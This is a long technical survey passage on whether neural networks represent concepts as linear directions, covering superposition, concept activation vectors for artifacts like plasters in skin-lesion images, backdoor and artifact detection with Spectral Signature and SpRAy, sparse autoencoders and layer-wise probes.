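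Angles between directions thus depend partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. Yao and colleagues accept the objection that training produces one particular set of weights, whose angles are facts about that network, but they reply that anyone who draws a more general conclusion should check whether the angles are stable across training runs. Park and colleagues deal with the arbitrary scale by measuring angles in a way that makes independent concepts perpendicular, which also makes the reading and moving vectors coincide. In their tests on LLaMA-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, independent concepts were nearly perpendicular. But according to *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, such right angles appear practically everywhere in these spaces, even where they shouldn't, so finding them is weak evidence for the theory.

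### More concepts than dimensions

A layer with 4,096 units can have at most 4,096 directions that are all at right angles to each other, just as a plane can have only two. A network may need to represent more concepts than that. Elhage and colleagues propose that it can do so by using directions that are nearly at right angles, an arrangement they call superposition.

In a space with many dimensions, nearly perpendicular directions are plentiful. The cosine between two random directions in *d* dimensions is typically about 1/√*d*, which is 0.016 for 4,096 units. If cosines up to some small fixed value are acceptable, the number of directions a layer can hold grows exponentially with its number of units. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that answers questions about images. Its last layer has 2,560 dimensions, and its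 vocabulary has 151,936 entries, each with its own direction.

When a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, the concepts interfere with each other, so each active concept slightly changes the readings of the others. Elhage and colleagues studied this in a small network that compresses five numbers into two and is trained to recover all five, using the same weights in reverse followed by a ReLU. When the five inputs were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each input was zero 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in directions that form a regular pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses "partial representation" for the stage in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions but still drops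 some, and "full representation" for the last stage, in which it stores them all.

The pentagon shows why it helps when few concepts are active at once. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, with a cosine of 0.31, and the others are 144° apart, with a cosine of −0.81. If only concept 1 is active and all the vectors have length one, the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 and applying a ReLU leaves 0.69 for concept 1 and zero for the rest, which is nearly right. If concepts 1 and 3 are both active, the readings are 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50 and −0.50. The same steps then give zero for both active concepts and a positive value only for concept 2, which is inactive. The scheme works as long as such combinations are rare.

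Garg and colleagues calculated how many units this takes if at most *k* of *m* concepts are active at once. Directions whose interference is below ε/*k* keep the total error below ε, and since random directions interfere by about 1/√*d*, the number of units has to grow roughly as *k*². They prove that *k*² log *m* units are enough, up to constant factors, and that no arrangement can use far fewer if a linear probe has to read every concept. Without that requirement, about *k* log(*m*/*k*) units are enough. A network can therefore satisfy the third claim, with every concept adding its own vector, and still fail the first because no linear probe can separate the concepts.

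Superposition means that removing an artifact can also alter other concepts. Anders and colleagues assume that concept directions are at right angles, but this can't hold exactly for every concept in a layer that stores more concepts than it has dimensions. The side effects may or may not be large, and Elhage and colleagues say it is unclear how much of what they found in toy networks carries over to real ones.

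### Why training might produce directions

Elhage and colleagues give several reasons to expect linear structure. A unit that compares its input with a template produces a larger output for a better match. The next layer begins with weighted sums, so it can pick out a concept in a single step if the concept has a direction. And if "square" has the same direction in red and blue pictures, whatever later layers learn about red squares also applies to blue ones.

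These are reasons why directions would be useful, but they don't show that training produces them. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) partly addresses this. As Lee and colleagues summarise it, the softmax and the usual training objective push a language model towards linear structure, though again only in the last layer. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) study how this structure develops during training and give exact formulas for a simple case.

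Their case has the same four kinds of picture, red or blue and square or circle, in equal numbers. They measure the cosine between the shift from circle to square in red pictures and the same shift in blue pictures. It is 0 in layer A and 1 in layer B. Each shift is the sum of a part common to both colours and a part that changes sign with the colour. In layer A these are (2, 2) and (2, −2), since adding them gives (4, 0) and subtracting them gives (0, 4). If ν is the squared length of the second part divided by that of the first, then

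cosine = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν).

Layer A has ν = 8/8 = 1 and a cosine of 0.

Yang and colleagues train a network with one hidden layer and no thresholds on such data. One can compute ν for the raw inputs and also for the outputs that the network should learn to produce. At the end of training, the hidden layer's ν is the square root of their product:

ν(hidden) = √(ν(inputs) × ν(targets)).

The final alignment therefore depends on the labels as well as the pictures. If the network has one output for shape and another for colour, the targets have ν = 0, and the hidden layer ends with a cosine of 1 however badly aligned the inputs were. If it has a separate output for each of the four combinations, the targets have ν = 1. Training would then worsen the alignment, from a cosine of 0.6 in the inputs to 0.33 in the hidden layer.

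Adding hidden layers raises the cosine in the last one when the targets are better aligned than the inputs. With *L* hidden layers, the input's ν is raised to the power 1/(*L* + 1) and the target's to the power *L*/(*L* + 1). If the inputs have a cosine of 0 and the targets one of 0.92, the last hidden layer ends at 0.67 with one hidden layer and 0.84 with three, and it approaches 0.92 as more are added. The cosine also rises from each layer to the next, which is consistent with the idea that inner layers suit concept directions better than pixels do. Small initial weights can bring the cosine close to 1 for a long stretch of training, even if it later settles at a lower value.

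The alignment determines how well a probe works outside the setting in which it was trained. Suppose blue squares and blue circles lie four standard deviations apart, and we classify them by shape along the direction found in red pictures. Under an approximation derived by Yang and colleagues, we would misclassify about 2% of the blue pictures if the cosine is 1, 16% if it is 0.5, and half of them if it is 0.

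For very wide networks with one hidden layer, Yang and colleagues prove that a ReLU never strengthens the alignment and usually weakens it. The alignment in these networks also depends more on the inputs and less on the targets. Even with perfect targets and further symmetry assumptions, the cosine before the ReLU reaches 1 only if the inputs start with a cosine of at least 0. If the shifts in the input are exactly opposite, they stay opposite. An opaque grey watermark comes close to producing opposite shifts in single pixels, since it darkens light skin and brightens a dark mole.

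Experiments with less artificial networks show the same main trends. The researchers trained small convolutional networks on computer-drawn shapes, using 1,000 images of each of the four kinds, with random size, orientation and background colour. Over 20 training runs, the alignment in the last layer was higher in deeper networks, and within an eight-layer network it rose from earlier to later layers. When the researchers removed the threshold-like step just before the point of measurement in DINOv3, a large vision model, the alignment for shape improved or stayed the same in every layer, as the theory predicts.

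The theory does not yet cover VGG-16, which combines many layers with ReLUs. Yang and colleagues have exact results for many layers without thresholds and for one hidden layer with them, but they describe deep networks with thresholds as a difficulty. They also assume that the output weights are always at their best values for the current hidden layer, and that all four combinations are equally common. The skin-lesion data violate the last assumption because they include no melanoma with a plaster. Training on these data therefore does not favour representing a plaster the same way beside melanomas as beside moles.

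### Circles and shells

Many experiments have found concepts that behave roughly like directions. Lee and colleagues list examples from grammatical gender to the latitude of cities, as well as concepts with other shapes.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around a circle, and the months around another. If each day is 1/7 of a turn from the next, the step from Monday to Tuesday and the step from Thursday to Friday point in almost opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.90. The seven steps add up to zero, so "one day later" has no average direction, much as the bright and dark spots cancelled out in the strip of pixels. A linear probe can still identify every day. Along Monday's direction, Monday has a reading of 1 and the next highest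 readings, for Sunday and Tuesday, are 0.62, so a boundary at 0.8 separates Monday from the other days. The circle therefore passes the first test but fails the second, as layer A did.

Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also use the circle to answer questions that require counting around the week, such as which day comes two days after Monday. When Engels and colleagues moved the internal state along the circle, the answer changed predictably. They still accept a form of linear representation, since the circle lies in a flat plane. They propose to keep the sum of concepts but allow a concept to take up a small subspace where a single direction isn't enough. Their definition of a multi-dimensional feature rules out saving the original version by counting the horizontal and vertical positions on the circle as two separate concepts. A feature is truly multi-dimensional if no rotation splits it into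 parts that are independent or that never occur together. The two coordinates of a point on a circle are not independent, because one nearly determines the other.

Token position in some recurrent networks is harder to describe as a direction. These networks read a sequence one item (a token) at a time, and Lee and colleagues report that they can store an item's position in concentric layers, like an onion. Position then corresponds to distance from the centre, whatever the direction. If the shells go all the way round, a linear probe cannot separate them. Suppose the outer shell contains (10, 0) and (−10, 0), and the inner shell contains (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Any weighted sum of the coordinates has opposite values at opposite points, so its values for the inner pair always lie between those for the outer pair, and no threshold can separate the two pairs. A probe that computes squared length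 can separate them, because it gives 100 for both outer points and 1 for both inner points.

Both cases refute the strong form of the hypothesis, but they come from models that process sequences and concern concepts with an order. "Has a plaster" has no obvious order or cycle, so the cases give little reason to expect a circle or an onion in VGG-16. If plasters appear in many forms, VGG-16 is more likely to represent them as layer A does, with a different direction for each form.

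### The number three in 46 vision models

Sonthalia and colleagues tested for that pattern in 46 vision encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a vector. They used ten changes of concept, such as "two" to "three", "clean" to "dirty" and "dog" to "horse". Each change appears in several visually unrelated settings. The number three, for instance, appears as dots, raised fingers, handwritten digits and rendered spheres, with 100 images per number in each setting.

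No photograph of two fingers has an exact counterpart with three, so the researchers paired two-finger images with three-finger images from the same setting, choosing the pairs that minimized the total distance between their vectors. Each pair gives a shift from "two" to "three". They then computed the cosine between each shift and the average of the other shifts in the same setting, and between each shift and the average shift from a different setting. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen pairs of images, and counted a result as positive if it was significantly higher than the result for the random pairs.

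| Change | Positive within a setting | Positive between settings |
|---|---|---|
| Dog to horse | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Young to old | 100.0% | 94.6% |
| Foggy to sunny | 99.6% | 85.5% |
| Clean to dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% |
| Two to three | 100.0% | 46.9% |
| Dry to wet | 97.8% | 18.3% |
| All ten changes | 99.1% | 52.2% |

The within-setting test is easy to pass. The average shift equals the average vector for "three" minus the average vector for "two", however the images are paired. Individual shifts will lean towards it whenever the two averages clearly differ, as they almost must if the network responds to the concept at all. The 99.1% is therefore much weaker evidence than it seems for a single direction within each setting. The cosines are more informative. For "two" to "three", they were between 0.45 and 0.59 in a vision transformer trained on labelled photographs, and between 0.51 and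 0.74 in CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. Some of the scatter must come from the image pairs, which differ in more than the number.

A positive cosine between settings can still indicate very little agreement. In the transformer trained on labels, 4 of the 12 comparisons for "two" to "three" were positive, with cosines of only 0.03 to 0.05. In CLIP, all 12 were positive, with cosines from 0.08 to 0.29, so the directions were still more than 70° apart. SigLIP, another model trained on captions, showed stronger agreement in some comparisons. For example, its direction from spheres had a cosine of 0.49 with the shifts between pictures of dots. Across the 46 models, those with more consistent shifts within settings also tended to have more consistent shifts between settings. Directions from one setting were better at classifying images from another in models with better agreement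 between settings.

The results suggest that a shared direction is more likely when the concept looks similar wherever it appears. A dog has much the same outline in a photograph and a sketch, while three fingers and the digit 3 have no visible feature in common. Plasters are in between, since they vary in colour and position but share a texture and sharp edges. The study measured only the final vectors of each encoder, so it doesn't show whether the inner layers of a convolutional network have separate directions for blue and green plasters.

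In the work on moles, Anders and colleagues took all their examples from the artifact's own class, so their plaster CAV covers only plasters beside benign moles. The most important setting is a plaster beside a melanoma, but there are no such photographs to compare the direction with.

### Claims about one model, layer, concept and dataset

Lee and colleagues conclude that the question of whether the linear representation hypothesis is true can't be answered as it stands. Counterexamples refute the strong form, but defenders of the weak form can always reply that a counterexample wasn't one of the features they meant. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim is testable only if it specifies a model, a layer, a concept and a dataset. Under their proposed definition, a layer represents a concept linearly if some linear readout of its activations predicts the concept with an average error below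 a stated limit on that dataset. The claim that the network uses the concept is separate, and testing it requires an intervention.

The experiments described so far support the demand for all four items, because a change in any one of them can reverse the result:

| What changes | What stays the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | "Two to three", direction from spheres tested on dots | No better than chance in the transformer trained on labels; cosine of 0.49 in SigLIP |
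| Layer | Plaster CAV added in VGG-16, ISIC 2019 | Mean probability of "melanocytic nevus" 0.00 at layer 0 and 0.94 at layer 10 |
| Concept | Probes on a network trained on the board game Othello | 62–75% accuracy for "black or white piece", 99% for "mine or yours" |
| Dataset | "Two to three" in the transformer trained on labels, direction from dots | Cosine of 0.50 on dots and 0.04 on fingers |

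The Othello result, which Lee and colleagues take from earlier work, shows how researchers could give up on a concept too soon. The squares of the board looked poorly represented until the researchers described the pieces from the point of view of the player to move.

But the four items are not enough. In layer A, a linear reading predicts "square" without error, so the layer represents the concept linearly by the proposed definition, yet no single vector turns circles into squares there. The phrase "linearly represented" in a paper therefore doesn't guarantee that adding a vector will work. Anyone making such a claim must also state whether it concerns a reading or a shift and, if it concerns angles, how they were measured. Yao and colleagues make a similar point about the first distinction when they discuss the two kinds of vector.

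The argument also goes too far if it means that only claims about one model and one concept are testable. The weak form is an existence claim, so one good example proves it, but it is too uninformative to be useful. Broader claims can also be tested, provided they predict where linear structure will appear. Yang and colleagues predict the alignment in a layer from the inputs, the targets and the depth, and an experiment could refute that prediction. Lee and colleagues themselves describe a study of language models in which linear relations appeared for facts whose terms often occur together in the training text, such as countries and their capitals, but not for rarer ones, such as companies and their chief executives. Sonthalia and colleagues estimate how often a direction carries over across 46 models and ten concepts.

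Two separate claims about plasters could be tested at layer 10 of the VGG-16 trained on ISIC 2019. The first is that a linear classifier on the layer's activations detects plasters in new photographs of benign moles with at most 5% error. The second is that pasting the same plaster onto photographs of moles and melanomas shifts the activations along one direction, with an average cosine of at least 0.8. Both thresholds are arbitrary, but they have to be set before the test. The first claim could be true even if the second is false, and adding or removing a plaster with a single vector depends on the second. Testing the second claim requires pairs of images that differ only in the plaster, including melanomas with plasters, which the collection lacks.

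## Collecting examples of the concept, including artifacts nobody has named

The ISIC 2019 photographs include no melanoma with a plaster, so an investigator must either take all the plaster examples from benign moles or create the missing pictures. The choice matters because a CAV is calculated entirely from two sets of examples, so any property besides the plaster that is more common in one set than in the other also becomes part of the direction.

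### What accompanies the concept

Suppose each concept adds its own vector to the activations. Subtracting the average activations without a plaster from the average with one then gives

Δ = *v*(plaster) + (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *v*(hair) + …,

where *p*₁ is the share of hairy moles among the photographs with plasters and *p*₀ is their share among the others. Every other concept contributes a term of the same kind. In the two-unit layer, a plaster moves the activations by (3, 4) and hair moves them by (5, 0). If 80% of the plaster photographs and 20% of the others show hair, Δ is (6, 4), which has a cosine of 0.94 with the true direction. If all of the first set and none of the second show hair, Δ is (8, 4) and the cosine falls to 0.89. Collecting more photographs with the same shares would not reduce this error. A linear classifier has the same problem, since hair helps it to tell the two sets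 apart.

Anders and colleagues found an extreme case in the ImageNet class "stole", a kind of long shawl. Some photographs in this class had rounded corners, and all of those showed the same person in the same blue stole. The researchers computed a CAV for the corners and removed it from the activations of VGG-16. Removing it at layer 4 made the corners contribute less to the class score, as intended. Removing it at layer 10 mainly reduced the contribution of the blue stole, while the corners became more important. A map of what the CAV responded to had highlighted the corners at both layers, so it did not reveal the problem. Anders and colleagues conclude that example images alone can't define this concept. However, someone could use an image editor to round the corners of any other photograph.

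The examples of shirt collars in the face photographs covered too narrow a range of people. The collar CAV came only from photographs of men. On photographs of women, it responded to long hair with a collar-like outline and to a pearl necklace, and removing the CAV didn't reliably reduce the influence of real collars.

### Positives, negatives and pairs

A CAV doesn't always need many examples. With only 30 pictures per concept, Kim and colleagues found that "arms" mattered more to a network's score for "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried. This agreed with earlier work, in which a network generated a picture of a dumbbell that included an arm holding it. But removing a concept may require a more accurate direction than ranking concepts does.

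The noise depends on the number of examples and the size of the layer. Suppose a layer has 10,000 units that vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and the concept moves the activation vector by a distance of 20. With 50 photographs in each set, the random error in the difference of averages has a length of about √(10,000 × 2/50) = 20, and the estimate has a cosine of about 0.71 with the true direction. With 500 photographs in each set, the error shrinks to 6.3 and the cosine rises to 0.95. Units in a real layer don't vary independently, so these figures are only a rough guide.

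For the negative set, Kim and colleagues often use random photographs. This would work badly for plasters, because a classifier could most easily tell moles with plasters from everyday photographs by detecting skin. Moles without plasters are better negatives, especially if they match the positives in skin tone, hair and camera. Kim and colleagues also describe relative CAVs, whose negatives show related concepts. For example, the negatives for "striped" are dotted and meshed textures, so the direction can't simply represent "textured".

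They also suggest sorting new images by their cosine similarity to the CAV to spot a bad set of examples. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes. When they sorted neckties by a CAV for "model women", the top three all showed women. If the photographs closest to a plaster CAV all showed hairy moles, the investigator would know to choose new examples.

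If the examples with and without the artifact come from several classes, the direction computed from them can also encode the class. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* therefore recommends taking both sets from one class. In one version of its datasets, each class has 500 images, and the artifact occurs in 10 images of the first class and 490 of the second. If we pool the classes, the second class makes up 98% of the images with the artifact and 2% of those without it, so the difference of averages contains 0.96 times the vector that separates the classes. Removing this direction would destroy much of the legitimate evidence. Using only one class eliminates this term, but one of the two averages then comes from only 10 images, and the result may not carry over to the other class, as in the collar example.

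Another option is to cut the concept out of its surroundings. In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) argue that whole images bring in background features that weaken the concept direction. They outline each concept with an image segmentation tool and use the outlined regions of other concepts as negative examples. Blacking out the rest of the image would create an artificial edge that the network might respond to, so in convolutional networks they pass the outline through the network along with the image and keep only the activations from inside it.

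The most direct way to make *p*₁ equal *p*₀ is to insert the concept into a picture and compare the activations before and after. Everything else in the picture then appears in both sets. Pahde and colleagues pasted real plasters onto other lesion photographs, and the same could be done with melanomas. But any property that accompanies every pasted plaster, such as a sharply cut edge or the lighting of its original photograph, becomes part of the direction. Pasting patches of plain skin into the negatives in the same way would help cancel these properties.

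### Unusual activations are a poor guide

All these choices assume that someone already knows about the artifact. People knew about the plasters, but a collection of a million photographs may contain artifacts that nobody has noticed. The photographs with those artifacts might be outliers in activation space.

Anders and colleagues tested this idea on CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs in ten classes. They made two versions of the training set, each with a grey 3 × 3 pixel patch in some images. In the Clever Hans version, the patch appeared in 25% of the airplane pictures. In the backdoor version, it appeared in 10% of all pictures, and they relabelled every picture with the patch as "airplane". A backdoor is a trigger that an attacker plants in the training data so that the network gives a chosen answer whenever the trigger appears.

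They trained a network on each version and used a method called Spectral Signature to look for outliers among the images labelled "airplane". The method finds the direction *v* along which the activations vary most, and gives an image with activations *a* the outlier score ((*a* − *m*) · *v*)², where *m* is the class average. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random image with the patch scores higher than a random image without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The AUC was 1.0 for the backdoor but only just above 0.5 for the Clever Hans patch.

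Images with the backdoor are easy to find because most of them don't show airplanes. A frog labelled "airplane" differs from real airplanes in almost every respect, and the patch must have a strong effect to outweigh the frog's features. The method therefore detects the unusual images rather than the patch. An image with a Clever Hans patch still shows an airplane, so the network could classify it correctly without the patch.

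Such a patch can easily go unnoticed. If it moves a quarter of the activation vectors by a distance *s*, it adds a variance of 0.25 × 0.75 × *s*² ≈ 0.19*s*² along its direction. When the activations also vary at right angles to this because of an unrelated property, such as how much sky the images show, the patch determines the direction of greatest variation only if *s* is more than 2.3 times the standard deviation of that unrelated variation. The experiment doesn't show that outlier detection must fail whenever a network relies on an artifact, because a network that had barely learned the patch would also give an AUC near 0.5.

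### Spectral Relevance Analysis

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) helps find artifacts nobody has named by comparing which parts of each image contributed to the class score. Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced it, and Anders and colleagues extended it to collections as large as ImageNet.

SpRAy starts by computing a relevance map for each image in a class. Anders and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the class score backwards through the network. In its basic form, each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a unit has a relevance of 4 and two inputs contributed 6 and 2 to its value, they receive 3 and 1. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the relevance values of the pixels add up to the class score. In practice, the researchers use variants of this rule in different parts of the network.

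SpRAy then builds a graph by linking each map to its nearest neighbours. Each link has a weight, for example exp(−*d*²/2σ²), where *d* is the distance between the two maps and σ sets the scale. The weight is 0.61 for maps σ apart and 0.01 for maps 3σ apart. If the same watermark contributed strongly in two photographs, their maps will usually have a strong link, even if the photographs otherwise differ.

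Next, a calculation called spectral embedding assigns a few coordinates to each map. Let *S* be the table of link weights and *D* a table with each map's total weight on its diagonal. The coordinates come from the eigenvectors of

*L* = *I* − *D*⁻¹*S*

with the smallest eigenvalues. Multiplying a list of coordinates by *L* subtracts from each map's coordinate the weighted average of its neighbours' coordinates. A small eigenvalue therefore means that linked maps have nearly equal coordinates. If the graph consists of two separate groups, one solution gives every map in the first group a 1 and every map in the second a 0. The groups are then easy to tell apart, whatever their shape in the original space.

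A standard clustering algorithm sorts the embedded maps into groups, and a separability score measures how distinct the groups are. The score comes from Fisher discriminant analysis, which compares the spread between the cluster averages with the spread within the clusters. For example, clusters at 1, 2, 3 and 11, 12, 13 have averages of 2 and 12. The squared distances of these averages from their midpoint add up to 50, and the squared distances of the points from their own averages add up to 4, so the ratio is 12.5. For clusters at 1, 5, 9 and 7, 11, 15, the ratio is 0.28. Anders and colleagues average the score over several clusterings and use it to rank the classes. They also recompute it with one cluster left out at a time to find the cluster that stands out most.

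Finally, a person looks at the pictures and relevance maps in each of the most distinct clusters and decides whether the pictures share an artifact. If they do, they can serve as positives for a CAV, and other pictures from the same class can serve as negatives.

The method depends on variation within the class. If every photograph in a class had the same watermark, the watermark would not set any group apart.

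### What the clusters revealed and missed

SpRAy detected most of the artifacts in Colored MNIST, where the artifacts were already known. Anders and colleagues trained a separate network for each coloured digit, and the separability score was high for six digits. For five of these, the network's accuracy fell below 30% when the researchers coloured all the test images, which confirmed that it relied on colour. Colour confused the network for the sixth, the digit 1, much less. SpRAy missed the artifact for the digit 8, whose score was close to zero even though its network often mistook coloured digits for an 8.

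In a more realistic test on ImageNet, the researchers inspected the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random, and judged for themselves which contained a likely artifact. Among the top 20, the score ranked classes with artifacts well above those without. In the other two groups, where artifacts were rare, the ranking was essentially random. Some of the lowest-scoring classes contained artifacts, so a low score doesn't rule out an artifact. The artifacts included a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks, two different watermarks on pictures of cartons, and mannequins wearing stoles.

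A high score doesn't prove there is an artifact either. In the class "swimming trunks", the two most distinct clusters contained ordinary pictures of swimming trunks. Only the third showed the suspicious feature, men's bare upper bodies. The score also varied with the layer the relevance maps came from.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested whether the clusters are accurate enough to label individual images. Most of its datasets had 1,000 images, with 10 in each rare combination of class and artifact. The table gives the share of images labelled correctly in the worst of the four groups, for versions of the data with two rare combinations and with one.

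| Property to detect | Classes | Two rare combinations | One rare combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background brightness | Dark or bright square | 81.8% | 98.4% |
| Opacity of a watermark | Smiling or not smiling | 20.0% | No usable labels |
| Hospital's colour cast | Healthy or cancerous tissue | 72.7%, one class only | 64.5% |
| Gender | Blond or not blond | No usable labels | No usable labels |

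The 20.0% for the watermark means that only 6 of the 30 unsmiling faces labelled as having a bold watermark had one. Even these results took a lot of manual work, because automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels and the researchers had to draw the cluster boundaries by hand on two-dimensional plots. They also knew what they were looking for, and doubt that someone who didn't could reproduce the results.

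The reproducibility study counts some clusters as failures because they formed around the wrong property. In the tissue images, a black bar in a few pictures stood out more than the colour cast, and all of those pictures happened to be in the same class. This interfered with labelling the colour cast, but someone searching for unknown artifacts would want to find such a bar. SpRAy is therefore more useful for suggesting artifacts than for labelling every image, at least when the rare groups are this small.

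### Candidate directions without labelled examples

Other methods look for concept directions in the activations themselves, without two labelled sets. Matrix factorisation arranges the activation vectors of many images as the rows of a table *X* and looks for two smaller tables such that

*X* ≈ *ZW*.

Each row of *W* is a candidate direction, and *Z* gives the strength of each direction in each image. The product *ZW* alone doesn't determine the directions, because (*ZM*)(*M*⁻¹*W*) equals *ZW* for any invertible table *M*. Non-negative matrix factorisation narrows the choice by allowing no negative numbers in either table, which suits activations after a ReLU.

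Non-negative factorisation can still miss the concepts a person has in mind. In layer B, the four pictures had activations (1, 0), (5, 0), (0, 1) and (4, 1), so "square" added (4, 0) and "blue" added (−1, 1). A non-negative factorisation with two directions must return (1, 0) and (0, 1). The strength of the first direction increases by 4 for a square and decreases by 1 for a blue picture, so it mixes shape and colour. The direction for "blue" contains a negative number, so the factorisation can't return it.

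A sparse autoencoder is a small network that can return more directions than the layer has units. This is useful because single units often respond to several unrelated concepts, as *ESSI* (2026) notes. For an activation vector *x*, the autoencoder computes

*z* = ReLU(*W*₁(*x* − *b*)) and *x̂* = *W*₂*z* + *b*,

where the entries of *z* are called latents and each column of *W*₂ is the direction of one latent. Training makes *x̂* close to *x* while penalising the use of many latents at once. Some versions simply keep the largest few latents and set the rest to zero.

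The resulting latents may not match human concepts. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) lists three common problems. One concept may split across several latents, a general latent may have gaps that more specialised ones fill, or concepts that often occur together may merge into one latent. Merging is the most worrying for artifacts, because a latent for "benign mole with a plaster" would mix the artifact with real evidence.

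Klotz and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders trained on the outputs of CLIP and of DINOv2, another large vision model. For each attribute people had labelled in the images, they searched for a small group of latents such that at least one was active when the attribute was present and none was active when it was absent. This rule suits a concept that splits into types, such as blue plasters and green plasters, but it suits their own example of a "striped belly" less well, because detecting that from one latent for stripes and another for bellies requires both to be active.

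A latent may match an attribute's labels because it responds to something that merely accompanies the attribute. To test for this, the researchers created pairs of images that differed in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain or a striped belly, and checked whether the matching latents switched on or off as expected. Autoencoders with more latents matched the labels better but tended to respond less reliably to these changes, and moderate sizes offered the best compromise. Part of the better match is due to chance, because more latents give more opportunities for an accidental fit. Even an untrained autoencoder scores higher with more latents, so the researchers subtracted its score. The results come from the final outputs of CLIP and DINOv2 and may not apply to the inner layers of VGG-16.

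These methods make candidates easier to find, but they don't show what a direction means or whether a classifier should use it. According to *Concept-SAE* (2025), the use of sparse autoencoders in vision has "largely remained passive", since researchers mostly check afterwards whether a model uses certain concepts. Klotz and colleagues need human labels to identify the latents.

Elisha and colleagues automate the naming too. Their system generates a list of visual attributes for each class, finds them in the images with a segmentation tool, and keeps those that occur often and together cover the object well. That may work for a bird's beak and feathers, but a plaster lies beside the mole, so the coverage rule would count against it. To find such artifacts, someone has to look at candidates outside the lesion too, and know enough about skin cancer to tell which ones are irrelevant.

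## Choosing the layer: what convolutional networks hold at each depth

An investigator who has photographs of moles with and without plasters still has to decide where in the network to compare the activations they produce. In VGG-16, the options are the input pixels, 13 convolutional layers and three fully connected layers. A plaster may be hard to detect in one of these and easy to detect in another, and the layer where a probe detects it best may be a poor place to remove it.

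### A later layer cannot add information

VGG-16 computes each layer's activations from those of the layer before and from nothing else, so no layer can contain anything about a photograph that the pixels don't. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, express this limit with a result from information theory called the data processing inequality. If *C* is the concept label, *X* the image and *H* the activations of any layer, then

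I(*C*; *H*) ≤ I(*C*; *X*).

Here I is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about the other. For "plaster or no plaster" it is at most one bit. The first filter layer of VGG-16 turns 150,528 numbers into 3,211,264, but these contain no more information about the plaster than the pixels do.

However, a layer can make information easier to use. Alain and Bengio print a photograph of a lion beside a page of hexadecimal digits that encodes the same lion. The digits contain more information than the picture, but a person would recognise the lion much faster from the picture.

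A layer can also discard information. The strip of 100 pixels shows both effects. Suppose half the strips have a bright spot at a random pixel, and consider two concepts, "has a spot" and, among the strips with one, "the spot is in the left half". For the second concept, the best weights on the raw pixels are +1 on the left and −1 on the right. The spot shifts the reading by +1 or −1, and the noise in the reading has a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the share of strips that the best linear reading misclassifies at three points.

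| Point of reading | "Has a spot" | "Spot in the left half" |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 31% | 16% |
| After the filters and threshold | 0.0004% | below 0.0001% |
| After summing over positions | 0.0004% | 50% |

The threshold makes both concepts easy to read, but the sum then destroys the second one. So concepts don't necessarily get steadily easier to read with depth, and the best layer for one concept can be useless for another.

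### Probes from the input to the last block

Alain and Bengio trained separate linear probes at many points in a network to predict the classes the network was trained on, leaving the network unchanged. Training such a probe is a convex problem, so it can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. They point out that the usual training objective directly rewards linear separability only in the last layer, so any separability in earlier layers is a by-product.

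One of their networks was ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier built from blocks that each add a correction to their input. The probes sorted ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes.

| Point in ResNet-50 | Channels | Error on held-back images |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 0.99 |
| Blocks 1 to 3 | 256 | 0.94 falling to 0.88 |
| Blocks 4 to 7 | 512 | 0.87 falling to 0.76 |
| Blocks 8 to 13 | 1,024 | 0.77 falling to 0.51 |
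| Blocks 14 to 16 | 2,048 | 0.41 falling to 0.31 |

The figure for the input is a weaker baseline than it seems. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio pooled each channel over the whole image, which leaves one number per channel. If they did the same to the input, its probe had only three numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Three numbers are too few to sort 1,000 kinds of object, so the 0.99 would show very little about the pixels.

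Later probes also had more channels, which might explain some of their advantage, but most of the improvement must come from the processing itself. The error fell by 0.26 between blocks 8 and 13, where the number of channels stayed the same, and rose slightly between blocks 7 and 8, where the number doubled.

A smaller experiment on the MNIST digits gives a better comparison with the input because it didn't need pooling. Alain and Bengio placed probes before and after every operation in a network with two convolutional layers. Before training, when the weights were random, the probes' test error already fell from 8% to 2% along the network, with the largest improvement at the first ReLU. After training, the error fell at almost every step. A probe can therefore do better on a layer than on the pixels even if the network has learned nothing, because random filters followed by a threshold can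 make digits easier to separate.

These probes all predicted the classes that the network was trained to recognise. A plaster isn't a class in ISIC 2019, so it may not become steadily easier to detect towards the output. The same method works with other labels, as Alain and Bengio note, but each concept needs its own sweep of the layers.

### Colours early, objects late

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) looked for concepts in single channels instead of training probes. They used photographs in which people had marked the pixels belonging to colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. For each channel, they set a threshold that its activations exceeded at only 0.5% of positions in the whole collection. They compared the regions above the threshold with the marked regions using intersection over union, which is the area both regions cover divided by the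 area at least one covers. If a channel's region has 100 pixels, the marked region has 150, and they share 50, the result is 50/200 = 0.25. A channel counted as a detector for a concept if the value was above 0.04, a lenient standard.

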